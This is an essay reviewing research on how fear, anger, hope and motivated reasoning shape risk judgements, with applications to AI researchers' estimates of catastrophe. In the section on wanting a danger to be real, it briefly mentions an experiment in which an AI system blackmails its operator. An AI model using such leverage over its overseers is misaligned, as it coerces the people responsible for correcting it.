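*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results on incidental fear, meaning fear unrelated to the decision at hand, from 68 samples with 9,544 participants. Some studies induced fear, for example with films or frightening memories, and others measured how anxious people generally were. On average, more fearful people took fewer risks or judged risks to be greater. The correlation was 0.22, so fear could statistically account for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

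The average correlation was 0.17 for estimates of how likely something is and 0.19 for risky choices, and the difference was not statistically significant. As with the toxicologists' ratings, these correlations don't show how far fear would move someone's p(doom).

The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Individual correlations ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, and in a few studies fearful people took significantly more risks. Results for likelihood estimates varied less than results for choices, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.27. Wake and colleagues tested many factors that might explain the variation, including the type of film or picture and whether the researchers called the emotion "fear" or "anxiety", but most made no clear difference.

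Clinical anxiety was an exception. Studies comparing people with and without anxiety disorders had an average correlation of 0.33, about twice the 0.16 in studies of ordinary differences in anxiety and the 0.15 in experiments that induced fear. Yet studies that produced larger differences in reported fear did not show larger effects on risk, so anxiety disorders may affect judgement through something other than the intensity of the fear, such as how long it lasts or the habits of thought that come with it. This makes it hard to say whether a researcher who has worried about AI for ten years would resemble the clinical patients or the people who watched a horror film in an experiment.

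### When fear changes estimates but not choices

The evidence that fear matters is weaker in experiments that induce an unrelated emotion and then offer people a gamble. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers, 2022) reviewed 28 experiments of this general kind and found that anger made people more willing to choose risky or uncertain options, but found no evidence of an effect from fear, sadness or positive emotions. These findings agree with the appraisal-tendency framework for anger but not for fear.

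A much larger experiment found no effect of any emotion. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports on a total sample of 7,000, recruited online. Different groups watched film clips meant to make them calm, happy, afraid and anxious, sad, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted, while a control group saw no clip. Participants then took risks with real money. Ratings from a separate group confirmed that the clips strongly affected the intended emotions. But none of the emotions detectably changed how much risk people took, compared either with each other or with the control group.

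This null result is more informative than most because the sample was so large and the participants had money at stake. In the earlier meta-analysis, the effect of fear on choices was larger when people could win something tangible (0.31 versus 0.14), so the experiment had a good chance of finding an effect if brief, unrelated fear generally makes people cautious. However, the researchers didn't ask anyone to estimate a probability, so fear might still raise people's estimates of a danger without changing their willingness to gamble.

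The effect of emotion may also depend on the kind of risk. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, compared a gamble with a 50% chance of paying £12 with one whose chance of paying £12 was unknown. Before valuing the gambles, participants saw either a nature documentary, a frightening scene from *The Shining*, or news reports about "mad cow disease", which had caused a food scare in Britain in the 1990s. The emotional films affected the valuations, but only among men. The effects were stronger when the odds were unknown, and stronger for the news reports than for *The Shining*.

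AI researchers also have to judge a risk whose odds nobody knows, and they hear about it from real events more than from horror films, so the study suggests that emotion could affect their judgement more than an ordinary gambling experiment would indicate. But Masters and colleagues found that individuals who reported more fear did not value the gambles differently, so the films' effect on people's choices may not have come from fear.

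People can also take risks to feel better. *Chasing emotional losses* reports that people in a worse emotional state chose riskier options, and suggests they were hoping for a large reward to improve their mood. This explanation applies to gambles that offer a reward, so it gives no reason to expect that feeling bad would lower someone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

### Anger and bad events

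*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's 2001 studies with 780 Americans recruited online. Reviewers approved the plan before the team collected data, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the result they like best. This precaution was useful because two of the original results, with p-values of 0.055 and 0.08, were significant only on a test for an effect in the predicted direction.

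The participants filled in questionnaires about how fearful, angry, happy and hopeful they generally were. They then compared their chances of experiencing 23 events with those of other people of the same age and gender. Some events were good, such as winning an award, and others were bad, such as developing cancer. The middle columns of the table give correlations with optimism. A negative number means that people who generally felt more of the emotion were less optimistic. The last column gives the results when the researchers statistically held fear and happiness constant.

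| Events judged | Fear | Anger | Angrier people, with fear and happiness held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | −0.39 | −0.15 | More optimistic |
| Good events | −0.18 | 0.06 (not significant) | More optimistic |
| Bad events | −0.36 | −0.28 | Less optimistic |
| Ambiguous events | −0.33 | −0.05 (not significant) | More optimistic |
| Unambiguous events | −0.36 | −0.19 | No clear difference |

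The team concluded that the evidence supported the framework for optimism overall and for optimism about good and ambiguous events, but not about bad events. The evidence also didn't support it for risk preference, which the team measured with a version of the disease problem that put 600,000 lives at stake. Angrier people were more willing to gamble, as predicted, but fearful people were not more cautious.

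The framework's distinctive prediction is that anger makes people less pessimistic than fear does, and even optimistic. In the replication, angrier people expected more good things to happen to them, but they also expected more bad things. The older, simpler theory that unpleasant emotions make people pessimistic was correct for bad events. An AI catastrophe is a bad event, so we shouldn't assume that researchers who are angry about AI development will underestimate its dangers.

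The general link between anger and optimism appeared only after the researchers allowed for the fact that angry people also tend to be more fearful and less happy. Without that adjustment, angrier people were less optimistic, with a correlation of −0.15 between anger and optimism. The adjustment is a fair way to isolate anger, since the framework is about what anger itself does. But if we know only that someone is angry, we should expect them to be somewhat more pessimistic than average.

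When Lu and colleagues used their own participants' ratings to decide which events were ambiguous, six of the seven were good ones, such as a doubled income or a good job offer. The result for ambiguous events may therefore largely repeat the result for good events. Many people would see human extinction as both uncertain and outside their control, which would make it "unambiguous" under the definition used in these studies. For unambiguous events, anger had no clear effect once fear and happiness were held constant.

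Hopeful people were more optimistic about ambiguous events, which was another unexpected result. Smith and Ellsworth describe hope as a pleasant emotion with low certainty and control, so under the framework it should affect these judgements much as fear does. After the researchers allowed for the other three emotions, hopeful people expected more good events but not fewer bad ones. If AI researchers are similar, a hopeful researcher might expect great benefits from AI without giving a lower p(doom) than others do.

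Because the replication only measured people's lasting tendencies, it can't show that these emotions caused the differences. Someone who has had a lot of bad luck may be angry and also have good reason to expect more bad luck. The team didn't repeat the fourth original study, in which experimenters induced emotions, so the replication neither confirms nor undermines that result.

### Emotions about the hazard itself

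Most of this research uses incidental emotions, which make a bias easier to identify. But researchers' fear of AI and anger about it are integral emotions, so experiments on incidental emotion are relevant to them only if the two kinds have similar effects.

Ferrer and Ellis tested this assumption in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions on risk* (2021), a meta-analysis of eight experiments with 5,336 participants. They induced fear or anger in the same way but varied what people judged afterwards. Some judged the threat that had caused the emotion (integral emotion), and others judged something unrelated (incidental emotion). Incidental anger lowered people's estimates of risk, but integral anger raised them. Where the two kinds of emotion had effects in the same direction, the integral effect was larger.

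This suggests that the average correlation of 0.22 for incidental fear may understate how much fear of a hazard affects judgements of that same hazard. But some of the larger effect could come from information, because material that makes people afraid of a threat usually also tells them something about it, and they may reasonably raise their estimates in response. Keeping the material the same doesn't entirely solve this problem, because the material is relevant to only one of the two judgements.

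The finding on anger is hard to reconcile with the experiment after 11 September, in which anger about the attacks lowered estimates of the risk of terrorism. The effect may depend on whether angry people think someone can deal with the threat. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) suggests that anger may reduce perceived risk most strongly when people are thinking about punishing a wrong or deterring another. Many Americans in late 2001 expected their government to do that. Someone who is angry with an AI company but thinks nobody can stop it may feel little of the control that anger is supposed to bring. No study has tested this explanation on AI researchers, so it is hard to predict whether their anger raises or lowers their estimates of risk.

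### Fear among financial professionals

Researchers have tried to induce fear in only a few groups of experts, one of which is financial professionals. In an experiment published in 2015, Cohn and colleagues asked some professionals to think about a stock market crash and others to think about a boom. Those who thought about a crash took significantly less risk. The researchers also found evidence that fear caused the difference, and proposed that fear could make investors more cautious after markets fall.

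In a 2008 study, Gilad and Kliger had professionals and students read short stories in which people either avoided risks or sought them out. The stories influenced both groups' later choices, but had a larger effect on the professionals. This is further evidence that experience with risky decisions doesn't necessarily protect people from irrelevant influences, though the stories may have worked by suggesting how to behave rather than by changing how anyone felt.

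The experiment with crashes and booms is closer to the situation of AI researchers, because the professionals were thinking about their own field. But comparing a crash with a boom can't show whether fear made one group more cautious or excitement made the other bolder. The experiment also measured how much risk the professionals took, so it doesn't show that fear changed how likely they thought another crash was.

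In *Emotions and market activity*, Gotsman, Noussair and Qu used virtual-reality videos to induce emotions in people before they traded in an experimental market. The videos did not affect prices, but what happened in the market strongly affected how the traders felt afterwards. Outside the laboratory, an observer who saw only that traders were fearful while prices fell could easily conclude that the fear had caused the fall, even if the fall had caused the fear.

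### Whether calm makes people more accurate

Researchers have studied calm much less than fear, and their experiments induce it in different ways. In the 2026 experiment, film clips unrelated to the gamble made people calm, and these people took no more risk than the other participants. This is some evidence against the worry that calm people are generally reckless, although feeling calm after a peaceful film is different from being calm about a threat.

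Self-distancing is closer to equanimity. It is a way of managing emotions in which people keep thinking about a problem but try to see it as an outsider would, for example by imagining what they would say to a friend with the same problem. *Emotion Regulation via Self-Distancing* (Mayiwar, 2023) presents three papers on how this affects decisions about risk. In general, people who took a more distant view relied less on gut feelings and thought more analytically, which in turn affected how much risk they took.

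In one of these experiments, Mayiwar and Fredrik Björklund asked people to think about something that was currently making them afraid or angry. Some tried to relive it, and others tried to view it from a distance. The researchers had expected fear and anger to affect judgement differently, and distance to weaken that difference, but they found no such difference. In an unplanned analysis, people who took the distant view were more optimistic about risks, apparently because they were less afraid.

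This fits the idea that reducing fear lowers estimates of risk, but nobody knew the participants' true chances, so the lower estimates may have been more or less accurate. Thinking more analytically may well improve judgement, but it doesn't guarantee a better answer when people have little evidence to analyse. A calmer person could argue more carefully for an estimate that is still too low.

Whether calming people improves their accuracy depends partly on the errors they were already making. After 11 September most people greatly overestimated the risk of terrorism, so reducing their fear would probably have helped. People in the 2025 replication tended to underestimate their own risk of misfortunes such as car accidents and cancer. On average they rated these as less likely to happen to them than to similar people, by 1.28 points on a scale from −4 to 4, where 0 means an equal chance. Fearful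 people showed less of this optimism, so fear may have made some of them more accurate, and calming them could have made their estimates worse.

That comparison isn't a perfect test of accuracy, because if a few people have most of the car accidents, most people really do have a below-average risk. But it is enough to show that we can't assume a calm person's estimate is correct and measure everyone else's bias against it. Calming a frightened researcher might bring their estimate closer to a calm colleague's without making it more accurate.

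Experimental markets offer a better test, because the experimenters know what the asset is worth. In *Bubbling with Excitement*, participants watched exciting chase scenes, a neutral historical documentary, a horror film or a sad drama before trading. The excited traders produced larger price bubbles, in which the price rises well above the asset's value. The bubbles after the documentary were not described as smaller than those after the horror film or sad drama. This suggests that excitement can harm judgement, but not that calm traders do better than frightened ones.

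For AI researchers, enthusiasm about a new system may therefore be as much of a concern as fear of it. A study could test whether calm makes short-term AI forecasts more accurate or only more optimistic. Some forecasters would practise self-distancing before answering questions about AI that will resolve within months, others would answer as usual, and the study would compare the two groups' accuracy.

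## How hope and dread bend reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Fear usually makes a danger seem more likely, but it can also make it seem less likely, because frightened people want the danger not to be real. This is a form of motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence in a way that favours a conclusion they want to reach. Someone who finds a lump may lie awake expecting cancer, or may decide that it is only a cyst and put off seeing a doctor.

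### How a wish affects reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. But wanting that conclusion affects how they build the case, usually without their noticing, so they feel objective when they aren't.

A wish can affect which evidence people look for. In one experiment, researchers led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The people who wanted to be introverts were quicker to remember times when they had behaved like introverts. The effect had limits. In a related experiment, extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had learned to value.

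What people want to be true can also affect how hard they test the evidence. Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Men's caffeine consumption made no such difference. Heavy consumers might have had other reasons to think caffeine safe, but then the men should have shown the same pattern.

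Finally, people may stop looking sooner when they like what they have found. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski called this "freezing" the process of considering hypotheses. In a 1992 experiment by Ditto and Lopez, which Decision Science News describes, people turned over cards to learn about a student. Those who disliked him turned over only a few cards before giving up on finding anything good to say. Kunda accepted that a wish can affect when people stop, but thought it could also lead them to use different facts and rules from the start.

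There is some evidence that an unpleasant feeling helps to cause this bias. People who freely agree to argue for something they don't believe often move towards that view afterwards, apparently to avoid feeling foolish. Kunda reports that their views did not shift if they had taken a tranquilliser, and shifted less if they blamed their unease on something else.

However, the wish may only affect which question people ask. Kunda points out that people who ask themselves whether they are extraverted tend to recall extraverted behaviour, whatever they want to be true. An AI researcher who asks "Could this system be safe?" may therefore collect different evidence from one who asks "How could this system fail?", even if neither wants a particular answer. If they ask those questions because their jobs require it, their risk estimates could differ without any emotional bias.

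### How dread can lower an estimate

A simple model shows how dread could reduce someone's estimate of a danger. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities in researchers. Suppose the evidence supports a probability p, but the person ends up with a belief q. Expecting harm is unpleasant, and the model sets the unpleasantness at δHq, where H is the size of the harm and δ is the pain of expecting each unit of it. Being wrong also has a cost, because false beliefs lead to bad decisions. The model sets this cost at (c/2)(q − p)², where c is large if mistakes are expensive. The person ends up with whichever belief minimises the total:

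δHq + (c/2)(q − p)²

At the minimum, a tiny change in q leaves the total unchanged, so δH + c(q − p) = 0. Rearranging this gives:

q = p − δH/c

If p = 0.20, δH = 0.03 and c = 0.3, then q = 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. Dread has halved the estimate, a shift of about −0.8 in log-odds. If δH/c is larger than p, the person believes there is no danger.

A little denial is tempting in this model because lowering the belief from 20% to 19% reduces dread by 0.0003 and adds only 0.000015 in error, a twentieth as much. Each further step adds more error than the last, and below 10% the added error outweighs the reduction in dread. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, derive a similar result from a more general model, in which expecting a good future makes people happier now but worsens their decisions. A little optimism typically does much more good than harm. Brunnermeier and Parker don't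 assume that people choose their beliefs consciously, and suggest that people start with an optimistic guess and think harder about it when more is at stake.

George Akerlof and William Dickens had applied the idea to dangerous jobs in 1982. In their model, as Brunnermeier and Parker summarise it, workers begin with accurate beliefs and choose an industry, knowing that they will later play down its hazards to avoid feeling afraid. They may then not invest in safety equipment. The model doesn't depend on employers hiding the hazards.

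Surveys of workers give this only limited support. According to Econlib's *Job Safety*, a study of 496 workers found that 24% of those in the safest industries considered their jobs dangerous, compared with 100% in the most hazardous ones, such as logging. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* describes workers who take jobs without fully understanding the risks, learn about them from experience, and quit if the risks are too high for the pay, which is roughly the opposite of growing denial. But a logger could agree that logging is dangerous and still underestimate the danger, as the person in the example does at 10%.

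In the model, c is the harm that a mistaken belief does to the person who holds it. One researcher's estimate of the risk from AI will usually have little effect on whether a catastrophe happens, so a mistake may do that researcher very little harm, even if it would be disastrous if everyone made it. The model therefore predicts more denial about a global catastrophe than about a faulty ladder.

### Electric shocks and wishful thinking

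Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues tested a very similar model in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024). They had 60 people in Amsterdam watch a striped pattern flash on a screen and say whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial, participants learned which tilt was dangerous. If it appeared, they had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds, whatever they answered. Accurate answers could earn them money, but believing they had seen the safe pattern would make the wait less frightening.

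Participants correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patterns and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. Each tilt was dangerous in some trials and safe in others, so a tendency to see one tilt more often can't explain the difference. In three more experiments, 1,054 people recruited online faced a loss of money instead of a shock, and the difference ranged from about 4 to 17 percentage points.

The experiments also tested what makes wishful thinking stronger or weaker. The formula above predicts more of it when the harm is greater and less when errors have worse consequences. Engelmann and colleagues' version also predicts that people will find it harder to deceive themselves when the evidence is clear.

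| What the experimenters changed | Predicted effect on wishful thinking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Made the pattern harder to identify | Increase | Increase in all four experiments |
| Raised the loss from £0.10 to £5 | Increase | No clear change |
| Raised the reward for accuracy, by up to 200 times | Decrease | No clear change overall |

The larger loss made people more anxious, and the larger reward made them concentrate harder and take longer to answer. So they noticed the stakes, but the stakes didn't change their wishful thinking in the way the model predicts.

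In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, and the reward helped some of them. Among people who sometimes counted the dots, a larger reward reduced wishful thinking. People who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant wishful thinking. Among those who never counted, the reward made no clear difference. Kunda had suggested that wanting to be accurate might make people work harder to justify the belief they prefer. That didn't happen here, but effort helped only when it gave people better evidence.

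Engelmann and colleagues therefore propose that people can deceive themselves freely up to some limit but not beyond it, and that clearer evidence lowers the limit. This may describe how people think about extinction better than the formula does. Under the formula, if the harm were ten times greater, someone with strong evidence for a 20% chance of catastrophe would believe that the chance was zero. With a limit, that person would understate the chance only as far as the evidence allowed, however terrible the outcome.

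This could also explain why people avoid information. Engelmann and colleagues cite a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, who were optimistic about their health but reluctant to take the test that would show whether they had inherited it. Without the result, they could stay optimistic. Evidence about future AI systems is ambiguous even when people don't avoid it, so it leaves a lot of room for wishful thinking.

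However, the effect on stated beliefs was small. In the shock experiment, participants on average put the chance that they had seen a dangerous pattern at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%. That is a shift of less than 0.06 in log-odds, whereas going from a 1% to a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe is a shift of 2.4. The average includes many patterns that were easy to identify, and participants had only seconds to persuade themselves. Researchers may have years to do so, but they also have colleagues who argue with them.

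### Why hope has less effect on probabilities

Hope seems to have a weaker effect than dread. In a fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues told 300 people that they would lose 50p whenever a certain pattern appeared, and told another 300 that they would gain 50p. Both groups could expect the same final payment. The people facing losses were about 14 points worse at identifying the pattern that meant a loss. The people hoping for gains were about 5 points worse at identifying the pattern that meant a gain, so they were slightly pessimistic. Some may have been hedging, because a reward for correctly reporting "no gain" would partly make up for the disappointment.

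Older experiments on hope had mixed results. In 1951, Marks asked children to predict whether they would draw a picture card from a pack. More of them said yes when a picture would win them a point than when it would lose them one, even though they knew how many pictures the pack contained. But predicting an event is different from giving its probability. Kunda notes that people who agree that an event has a 60% chance might still differ over whether to call it "slightly" or "somewhat" likely, depending on what they want to happen.

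In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu tested whether wanting an outcome makes people judge it more probable. In several of their experiments, people saw a display of two colours and estimated the chance of drawing one of them at random. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would cost them money. According to Engelmann and colleagues, a 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that people tended to predict the outcomes they wanted, but found no good evidence that they gave those outcomes higher probabilities.

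A hopeful AI researcher might therefore say that things will probably turn out well and still give the same p(doom) as a less hopeful colleague. But most of these experiments involved small prizes and fairly clear odds. Sports fans care much more about the outcome, and the evidence about who will win is harder to interpret. In *Hope over Experience* (2011), Massey, Simmons and Armor followed American football fans through the 2008 season. The fans were too optimistic about their favourite teams, and were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks, even though they saw results every week and had a financial incentive to be accurate. In later work by Simmons and Massey, offering fans up to $50 for accuracy didn't correct their optimism either.

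Feedback alone may not correct a researcher's hopes. A sports fan can blame a defeat on an injury or a bad refereeing decision, then expect the team to win the next game. Researchers who make short-term forecasts about AI could explain away their misses in the same way, unless they keep a record of their forecasts and review it as a whole.

### Optimism bias and learning from bad news

Optimism bias is a systematic tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports. Tali Sharot and others proposed in 2011 that it persists because people learn more from good news than from bad. In their standard task, people estimate their own chance of misfortunes such as burglary or card fraud, see how common each one is among people like them, and then estimate again. They tend to change their estimates more when the statistic is lower than their first estimate than when it is higher.

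Shah and other critics argued in 2016 that people who reason without bias could produce the same pattern. Suppose someone thinks that 40% of people like her suffer a burglary, but puts her own chance at 25% because she believes her good locks halve her odds. She then learns that the true average is 30%. The usual scoring counts this as bad news because 30% is higher than her 25%, but she has learned that burglary is rarer than she thought. If she still believes her locks halve her odds, she should lower her estimate to about 18%. The researcher will then record that she ignored bad news, although she reasoned correctly. Most people think their own risks are below average, so scoring errors like this could make a whole group look optimistic.

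Sharot's group disputes this. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) report that the effect survives three tests and appears for both good and bad events. They also argue that the critics' methods are flawed. Some studies sorted the news by people's estimates of the average, which avoids the mistake in the burglary example, and still found the bias. But Burton and others renewed the criticism in 2022, and the dispute continues.

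The dispute may matter less for estimates of extinction than for estimates of personal risk. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, found that people also seemed to learn more from good news than from bad news about the population as a whole, but that their prior beliefs could account for this. Garrett and Sharot considered the bias robust only for people's estimates of their own risk. A p(doom) is an estimate about the world, though anyone who gives a high one is also predicting danger to themselves and their family.

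Threat seems to remove the asymmetry. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues, 2018), one group of participants did the task while expecting to give a speech on a surprise topic to a panel of judges, though they never had to give it. The others expected only to write a short essay that nobody would judge. The group expecting the speech no longer favoured good news. People whose skin conductance and reported anxiety rose more also took more account of bad news. The researchers found a similar pattern among firefighters on duty, whose sense of threat varied naturally.

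The speech had nothing to do with burglary or fraud, so the anxiety was incidental, and it seems to have made people's learning more balanced. But the laboratory groups were small, with 19 people expecting the speech and 16 expecting the essay. If the critics are right about the task, balanced scores also may not mean accurate learning.

A longer-lasting threat had a different effect. Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, compared 65 people in France who did the task during the pandemic's state of emergency with 58 who did it before or after. The optimistic bias faded during the pandemic and later returned. While it had faded, people learned less from good news but not significantly more from bad news.

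The two studies suggest that brief alarm might make an AI researcher pay proper attention to a worrying test result, while years of worry might make reassuring results less persuasive. In both cases good and bad news would have more equal effects, but the researcher who had worried for years would be using less of the available evidence.

These findings also seem to conflict with the shock experiments, in which the threat of a shock or a loss led people to deny bad news, possibly because they were judging the thing they feared and could not prevent it. A general sense of threat may make people more alert to bad news, while dread of a particular hazard gives them a motive to deny it. An AI researcher who fears AI could experience both effects, and which is stronger may depend on whether they feel able to do anything about the danger.

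### The Space Shuttle

Experts' estimates of the chance of a disaster can rarely be checked, because few such disasters happen often enough. The Space Shuttle is an exception. After the Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. He found that engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000, about a thousand times lower.

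NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions in total and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. If it had been the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. The real risk must have changed over thirty years, but not by enough to make the managers' figure plausible.

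The managers couldn't have learned such a low figure from experience. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the programme, and even with a 1 in 100 risk there was a 79% chance that the first 24 would succeed. Feynman also described an earlier flight on which hot gas burned a third of the way through a rubber seal of the kind that later failed on Challenger. Officials took this to show a safety factor of three, but the seals weren't designed to burn at all, so the damage meant something was wrong. This looks like the lenient testing of welcome evidence that Kunda describes.

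The managers may not have been deceiving themselves. Feynman thought they might have exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or might have believed their figure because they communicated so badly with the engineers. Neither dishonesty nor ignorance requires motivated reasoning. We also can't say that the engineers were more accurate because they were more afraid, since they knew the hardware better and nobody measured how either group felt.

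Weather forecasters soon learn of their errors, but the Shuttle managers could hardly tell from their record of successful flights whether the vehicle was safe or dangerous. Researchers estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe are in a similar position, because we would expect to have seen no catastrophe so far whether the risk is moderate or tiny.

### When people need the danger to be real

Some people have reasons to want a danger to be real. A researcher who has spent ten years on the risk that AI systems will deceive their makers would lose a good deal if that risk turned out to be negligible. The work would seem less important, grants might be harder to get, and sceptical friends would have been right. The researcher can want the risk to be real without wanting a catastrophe.

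The model can include this motive. If believing in the danger brings a benefit b for each unit of probability, the formula becomes:

q = p + (b − δH)/c

With the same numbers as before and b = 0.06, q is 0.30 instead of 0.10. If b is 0.03, the two motives cancel out and the person believes the correct 0.20, despite strong feelings both ways. An accurate estimate therefore doesn't show that its author had no motives.

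The evidence for this upward bias is thinner than for denial. In two experiments from the 1960s that Kunda describes, people who had put a lot of effort into preparing for a test, or expected to, thought they were more likely to have to take it. Someone who has spent a career preparing for a disaster is in a similar situation. But in one of the experiments, people's percentage estimates for others in the same situation did not differ, so the effort may have changed how they described the chance more than what they thought it was.

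A frightening result can also be exciting, which gives scientists a related motive to believe it. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan says that expert scientists sometimes judge evidence to fit their wish to see exciting conclusions confirmed. An experiment in which an AI system blackmails its operator will get more attention than one in which it follows instructions. A researcher who wants to publish the blackmail result may look less hard for flaws in the experiment.

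Some people also expect the worst to avoid disappointment, which psychologists call defensive pessimism. Engelmann and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire. People who scored higher tended to show less wishful thinking, but the relationship was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded people who had found the instructions difficult. Defensive pessimism could raise a person's estimate of a risk even if their career had nothing to do with the hazard.

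People on each side of the argument about AI can therefore name a motive for the other. Those who build AI systems may have pay and prestige at stake, and those who warn about them may have a reputation for foresight to protect. These motives don't show who is mistaken. A more informative test would be to find people whose motives changed while their evidence stayed the same, such as researchers who moved between a company and a safety organisation, and see whether their risk estimates changed after the move. If the estimates changed first, the researchers may have moved because of what they already believed.

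## How a group comes to share an emotional stance

A researcher who moves from an AI company to a safety organisation also gets new colleagues, who may be more frightened or more hopeful than the old ones. A group can come to share a feeling because the people who join already have it, because members catch it from each other, or because the group approves of some feelings and discourages others. Members may also share a motive to believe that a danger is small or large. Only some of these influences change anyone's estimate of the danger.

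### Who joins and who stays

Suppose 200 people finish degrees in AI. By chance, half have mostly worked on experiments in which systems misbehaved, and they put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. The other half have mostly seen systems behave well and put it at 2%, so the average is 6%. Each estimate is reasonable given what that person has seen, and nobody's feelings affect it.

They then look for jobs. Of the 100 people who say 10%, 80 join a safety organisation and 20 join a company. Of the 100 who say 2%, 20 join the safety organisation and 80 join the company. On the first day, before anyone has spoken to a colleague, the average estimate is 8.4% at the safety organisation and 3.6% at the company, a gap of 0.9 in log-odds. The safety organisation will probably also be more anxious from the start, since more of its members put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%.

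Departures can widen the gap. If half of the 20 less worried people leave the safety organisation, its average rises to 9.1% even though nobody has changed their mind. This selection effect can mislead an outsider who surveys only one group, even if every member is unbiased.

Economists have modelled similar sorting. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) mentions work by Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it.

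Selection may also explain some of the confidence at US nuclear weapons laboratories, where the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson did fieldwork. He told the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that he had expected to find conservatives, but met many Democrats and some people who had protested against the Vietnam War. They shared a strong belief that nobody would ever use the weapons. One scientist said he could never work on conventional weapons because it would be immoral, but felt comfortable working on nuclear ones because he believed they would never be used.

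People who expect a nuclear war would presumably rather work elsewhere, so the laboratories may have hired people who already believed there wouldn't be one. But Gusterson met the scientists after they had taken the job, so some may have come to believe this only once they needed to justify their work. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton called the belief a form of denial.

### Catching feelings from colleagues

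In emotional contagion, people pick up a feeling from someone else, partly by copying that person's expression and tone of voice without noticing. It can also happen through writing. In a 2014 experiment on about 690,000 Facebook users, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock hid some of the positive or negative posts by users' friends. The users' own posts then shifted in the same direction as the posts they saw, but by no more than about one word in a thousand. Colleagues who share an office for years may affect each other much more, but this experiment can't show that they do, or that the feelings they catch change their estimates of risk.

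A colleague's fear might be a reasonable response to results you haven't read, but when several colleagues are afraid, you risk counting the same evidence several times. Suppose one colleague's fear warrants a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise an estimate of 1% to about 2%. If five colleagues are afraid and you treat them as independent witnesses, you multiply the odds by 32 and arrive at about 24%. But if four of them are afraid only because the fifth is, the estimate should be about 2%. The same mistake with five calm colleagues would make an estimate much too low. Calm bystanders can also discourage people from raising an alarm.

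Contagion is hard to separate from persuasion outside an experiment. According to MIT News, Gusterson had feared for years that he would die in a nuclear war. His views began to soften when he debated a weapons scientist at a local high school. The scientist believed passionately that his work was important and honourable. Three years later Gusterson moved to Livermore, where the scientist worked, to begin his research. The scientist may have given him good arguments, or his confidence may have been reassuring in itself.

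### Restraint among climate scientists

Groups also have norms about which feelings members may show. These norms might only lead people to hide their feelings, but they could also affect their estimates of risk if people treat an alarming conclusion as a lapse of self-control.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists' shared values of restraint and dispassion lead them to demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for mild ones. Brysse and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama". Their main evidence comes from earlier reviews of the projections made by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

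| Subject | Projection | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | A rise of less than 2 mm a year (2001 report) | It rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Temperature | Several reports | The first report was too high; the next three, taken together, were about right |
| Arctic summer sea ice | Models in the 2007 report | The ice shrank faster than in any of the models |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | A range of scenarios from 1999 | Emissions were near the top of the range until the financial crisis |
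| Hurricanes | The strongest storms will probably become stronger | A later panel of ten experts broadly agreed |
| Thawing permafrost | Left out of the projections | It holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere |

These comparisons are good evidence against the charge that climate scientists habitually exaggerate, but weaker evidence of a bias towards calm. The clearest underestimates are for sea level and sea ice. Emissions depend on the world economy, and some people argue that the scenarios were never meant as short-term forecasts. The hurricane comparison is between one expert opinion and another. The reviews also used much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

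Brysse and her co-authors also interviewed scientists about how they had reached their conclusions. The scientists who wrote the 2007 IPCC report knew that parts of the Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than their models predicted. They decided not to estimate how much faster the ice might flow in future, and projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several of the IPCC scientists said they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had.

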